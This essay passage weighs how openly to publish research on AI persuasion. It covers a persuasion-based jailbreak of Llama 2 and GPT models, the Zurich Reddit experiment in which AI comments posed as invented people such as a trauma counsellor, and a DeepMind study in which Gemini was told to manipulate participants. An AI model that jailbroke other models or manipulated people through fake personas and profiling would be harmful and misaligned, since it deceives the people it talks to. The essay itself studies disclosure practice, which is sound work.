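In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) used persuasion on the models themselves. They listed 40 persuasion techniques from social science and trained a model to reword forbidden requests with them. For example, the rewording might add a claim of expert endorsement or a description of the good an answer would do. Within ten attempts per request, the method succeeded more than 92% of the time against Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

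The researchers told Meta and OpenAI, which make these models, about their findings before publishing. The paper includes the list of techniques, examples and several possible defences. The researchers withheld the trained rewording model and the code around it so that nobody could use them to convert harmful requests in bulk.

This division makes sense because developers needed to know that persuasion worked, and the examples gave them something to test against. The techniques were old, so people who manipulate others could learn little from the list. The withheld tool would have saved an attacker the most labour. A private warning was also practical because only a few companies had to receive it.

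### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView without telling its users or moderators. In some comments, the AI posed as an invented person, such as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. In one version of the experiment, a second model guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts so that the first could tailor its reply. A draft summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), reported that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones.

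The researchers told the moderators about the experiment afterwards, and the moderators told the forum in April 2025. The moderators complained that the experiment had broken their rules on AI content and asked the university to stop publication. The university at first replied that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers then decided not to publish.

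The main complaint was that people had not consented to the experiment. They had argued about personal matters with someone who did not exist, and all of the harm to them occurred before anyone wrote a paper. The experiment would have been equally wrong if the comments had persuaded nobody. Dönmez and Falenska used posts from the same forum but showed the AI replies only to paid raters, which avoided this problem but gave them weaker evidence.

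Consent still matters to publication because letting researchers publish experiments on people who never agreed to take part gives others a reason to run more of them. This argument supports refusing to publish even harmless results, so it is separate from the question of whether publication helps attackers.

Secrecy is harder to justify as a way to stop attackers. Propagandists already knew how to invent sympathetic characters. It was more useful for them to learn that accounts posing as such characters could go undetected for months on a forum where people ask to hear opposing arguments. Reddit and its moderators also needed to know this, and could respond by checking new accounts.

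The outcome did little to help defenders. The main result is public and could encourage attackers, but no journal has reviewed the full paper, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the comparison with human comments was fair. A report to Reddit's security staff, followed by an independent check of the data, would have helped defenders more without rewarding the researchers with a publication.

### A toolkit for measuring manipulation

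Google DeepMind was much more open about its 2026 study of harmful manipulation. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announced that the company was releasing all the materials needed to run human studies with the same method. The paper by Akbulut and colleagues includes the arguments that the comparison group read, the wording of petitions and donation appeals, the survey questions and definitions of eight manipulative cues. The team wrote only that they "aim to publicly release" the data.

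Taken literally, King's promise covers the instructions that made Gemini manipulate people, since nobody could repeat the study without something equivalent. How much those instructions would help an attacker may depend on the topic. In the public policy experiments, telling the model to use manipulative cues made no detectable difference to its success, compared with giving it only a hidden goal. The instructions mattered more in the health experiments. Among people who initially preferred the other food supplement, 55% switched when the model was told to manipulate them, compared with 41% when it had only the goal and 46% among those who read cards.

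An attacker could also learn from the general findings. In the conversations about policy, appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in belief and behaviour, while disparaging other groups and casting doubt on other sources of information correlated with more change in belief. This doesn't establish that fear and guilt make persuasion less effective, because the model may use them more when people resist. A propagandist could still try avoiding fear and guilt, and withholding the instructions would not prevent that.

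The experimental design may be the part of the toolkit that helps an attacker most. A propaganda firm could use it to compare its own messages, which would be more useful than one finding about one model. But firms can already run such comparisons with ordinary survey tools, and they don't need DeepMind's careful questions about trust in AI. AI developers and public institutes gain more, because they need results they can compare across models and countries. The release therefore seems reasonable, as long as the data doesn't include conversations labelled with their effects.

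### Rebuilding a withheld prompt

If a paper describes a strategy, a reader can ask a chatbot to write the prompt from that description, so withholding the original may protect very little. Kao and colleagues withheld their prompt, but a model could write a similar one from their outline in seconds.

Elaborate instructions may not even be necessary, because chatbots can evidently manipulate when told to. Civic and Responsible AI's *AI oversight* summarises a study in which researchers told chatbots to manipulate a simulated user, and human annotators found manipulation in about 84% of the conversations.

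The objection is much weaker when a team has found its prompt by testing many versions on people. A chatbot can write a plausible prompt from a description, but the attacker would need an expensive test to learn whether it works as well as the original. Suppose people's ratings after a conversation typically vary by 20 points on a 100-point scale. By a standard calculation, detecting a one-point difference between two prompts would take about 6,300 people for each. At £1.80 per conversation, the rate assumed earlier for the *Science* study, the test would cost almost £23,000.

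A large campaign can avoid much of this cost by testing on its real audience, and a fraudster can count payments to see what works. Withholding a tested prompt therefore protects best against attackers who have neither money nor a steady supply of targets. Kao and colleagues never tested their prompt on readers, so withholding it probably adds no more than an hour to an attacker's work.

Tested prompts also go out of date. When Chen, Kalla and Le tried the instruction that did best in the *Science* study on GPT-4.1, it made the model less persuasive than a plain instruction did. If a prompt loses its advantage with the next generation of models, a team may only need to withhold it for a year or so.

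### What secrecy costs other researchers

Withholding material also makes mistakes harder to find. Akbulut and colleagues changed their results on manipulative cues after finding an error in how they had filtered their data. They caught it themselves, but outsiders can find such errors only if they have the data. A false finding can also do harm, for instance if a developer trains its detector to look for the wrong cues.

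Readers can usually check a study's calculations without seeing the dangerous parts. They need each participant's ratings and group, which don't show how to persuade anyone. The UK AI Security Institute chose to release this data and withhold the dangerous parts for the 2026 study of expert persuaders.

Other researchers can also test a finding with their own prompt. If chatbots persuade better when they supply more facts, the result should hold for any reasonable wording, and a success with new wording is stronger evidence than an exact repetition. A failure is harder to interpret because the original claim may be false or the new prompt may be worse, and only someone who has seen both prompts can tell which. A journal could ask an independent referee to run the original prompt in confidence.

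It is harder to arrange for outside researchers to build on withheld work than to check it. OpenAI's four partners could study the largest GPT-2 before its release, but a doctoral student without contacts had no such access. Vetted access favours well-known institutions, and negotiating each agreement takes time that small teams don't have. Secrecy therefore slows some defensive research as well as some attacks, and nobody has measured which it slows more.

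A planned release date would reduce this drawback, but companies withdraw old versions of commercial models, so a prompt released two years later may be impossible to run on the model that produced the original result. A team that intends to wait should have someone independent repeat the experiment while the model is still available.
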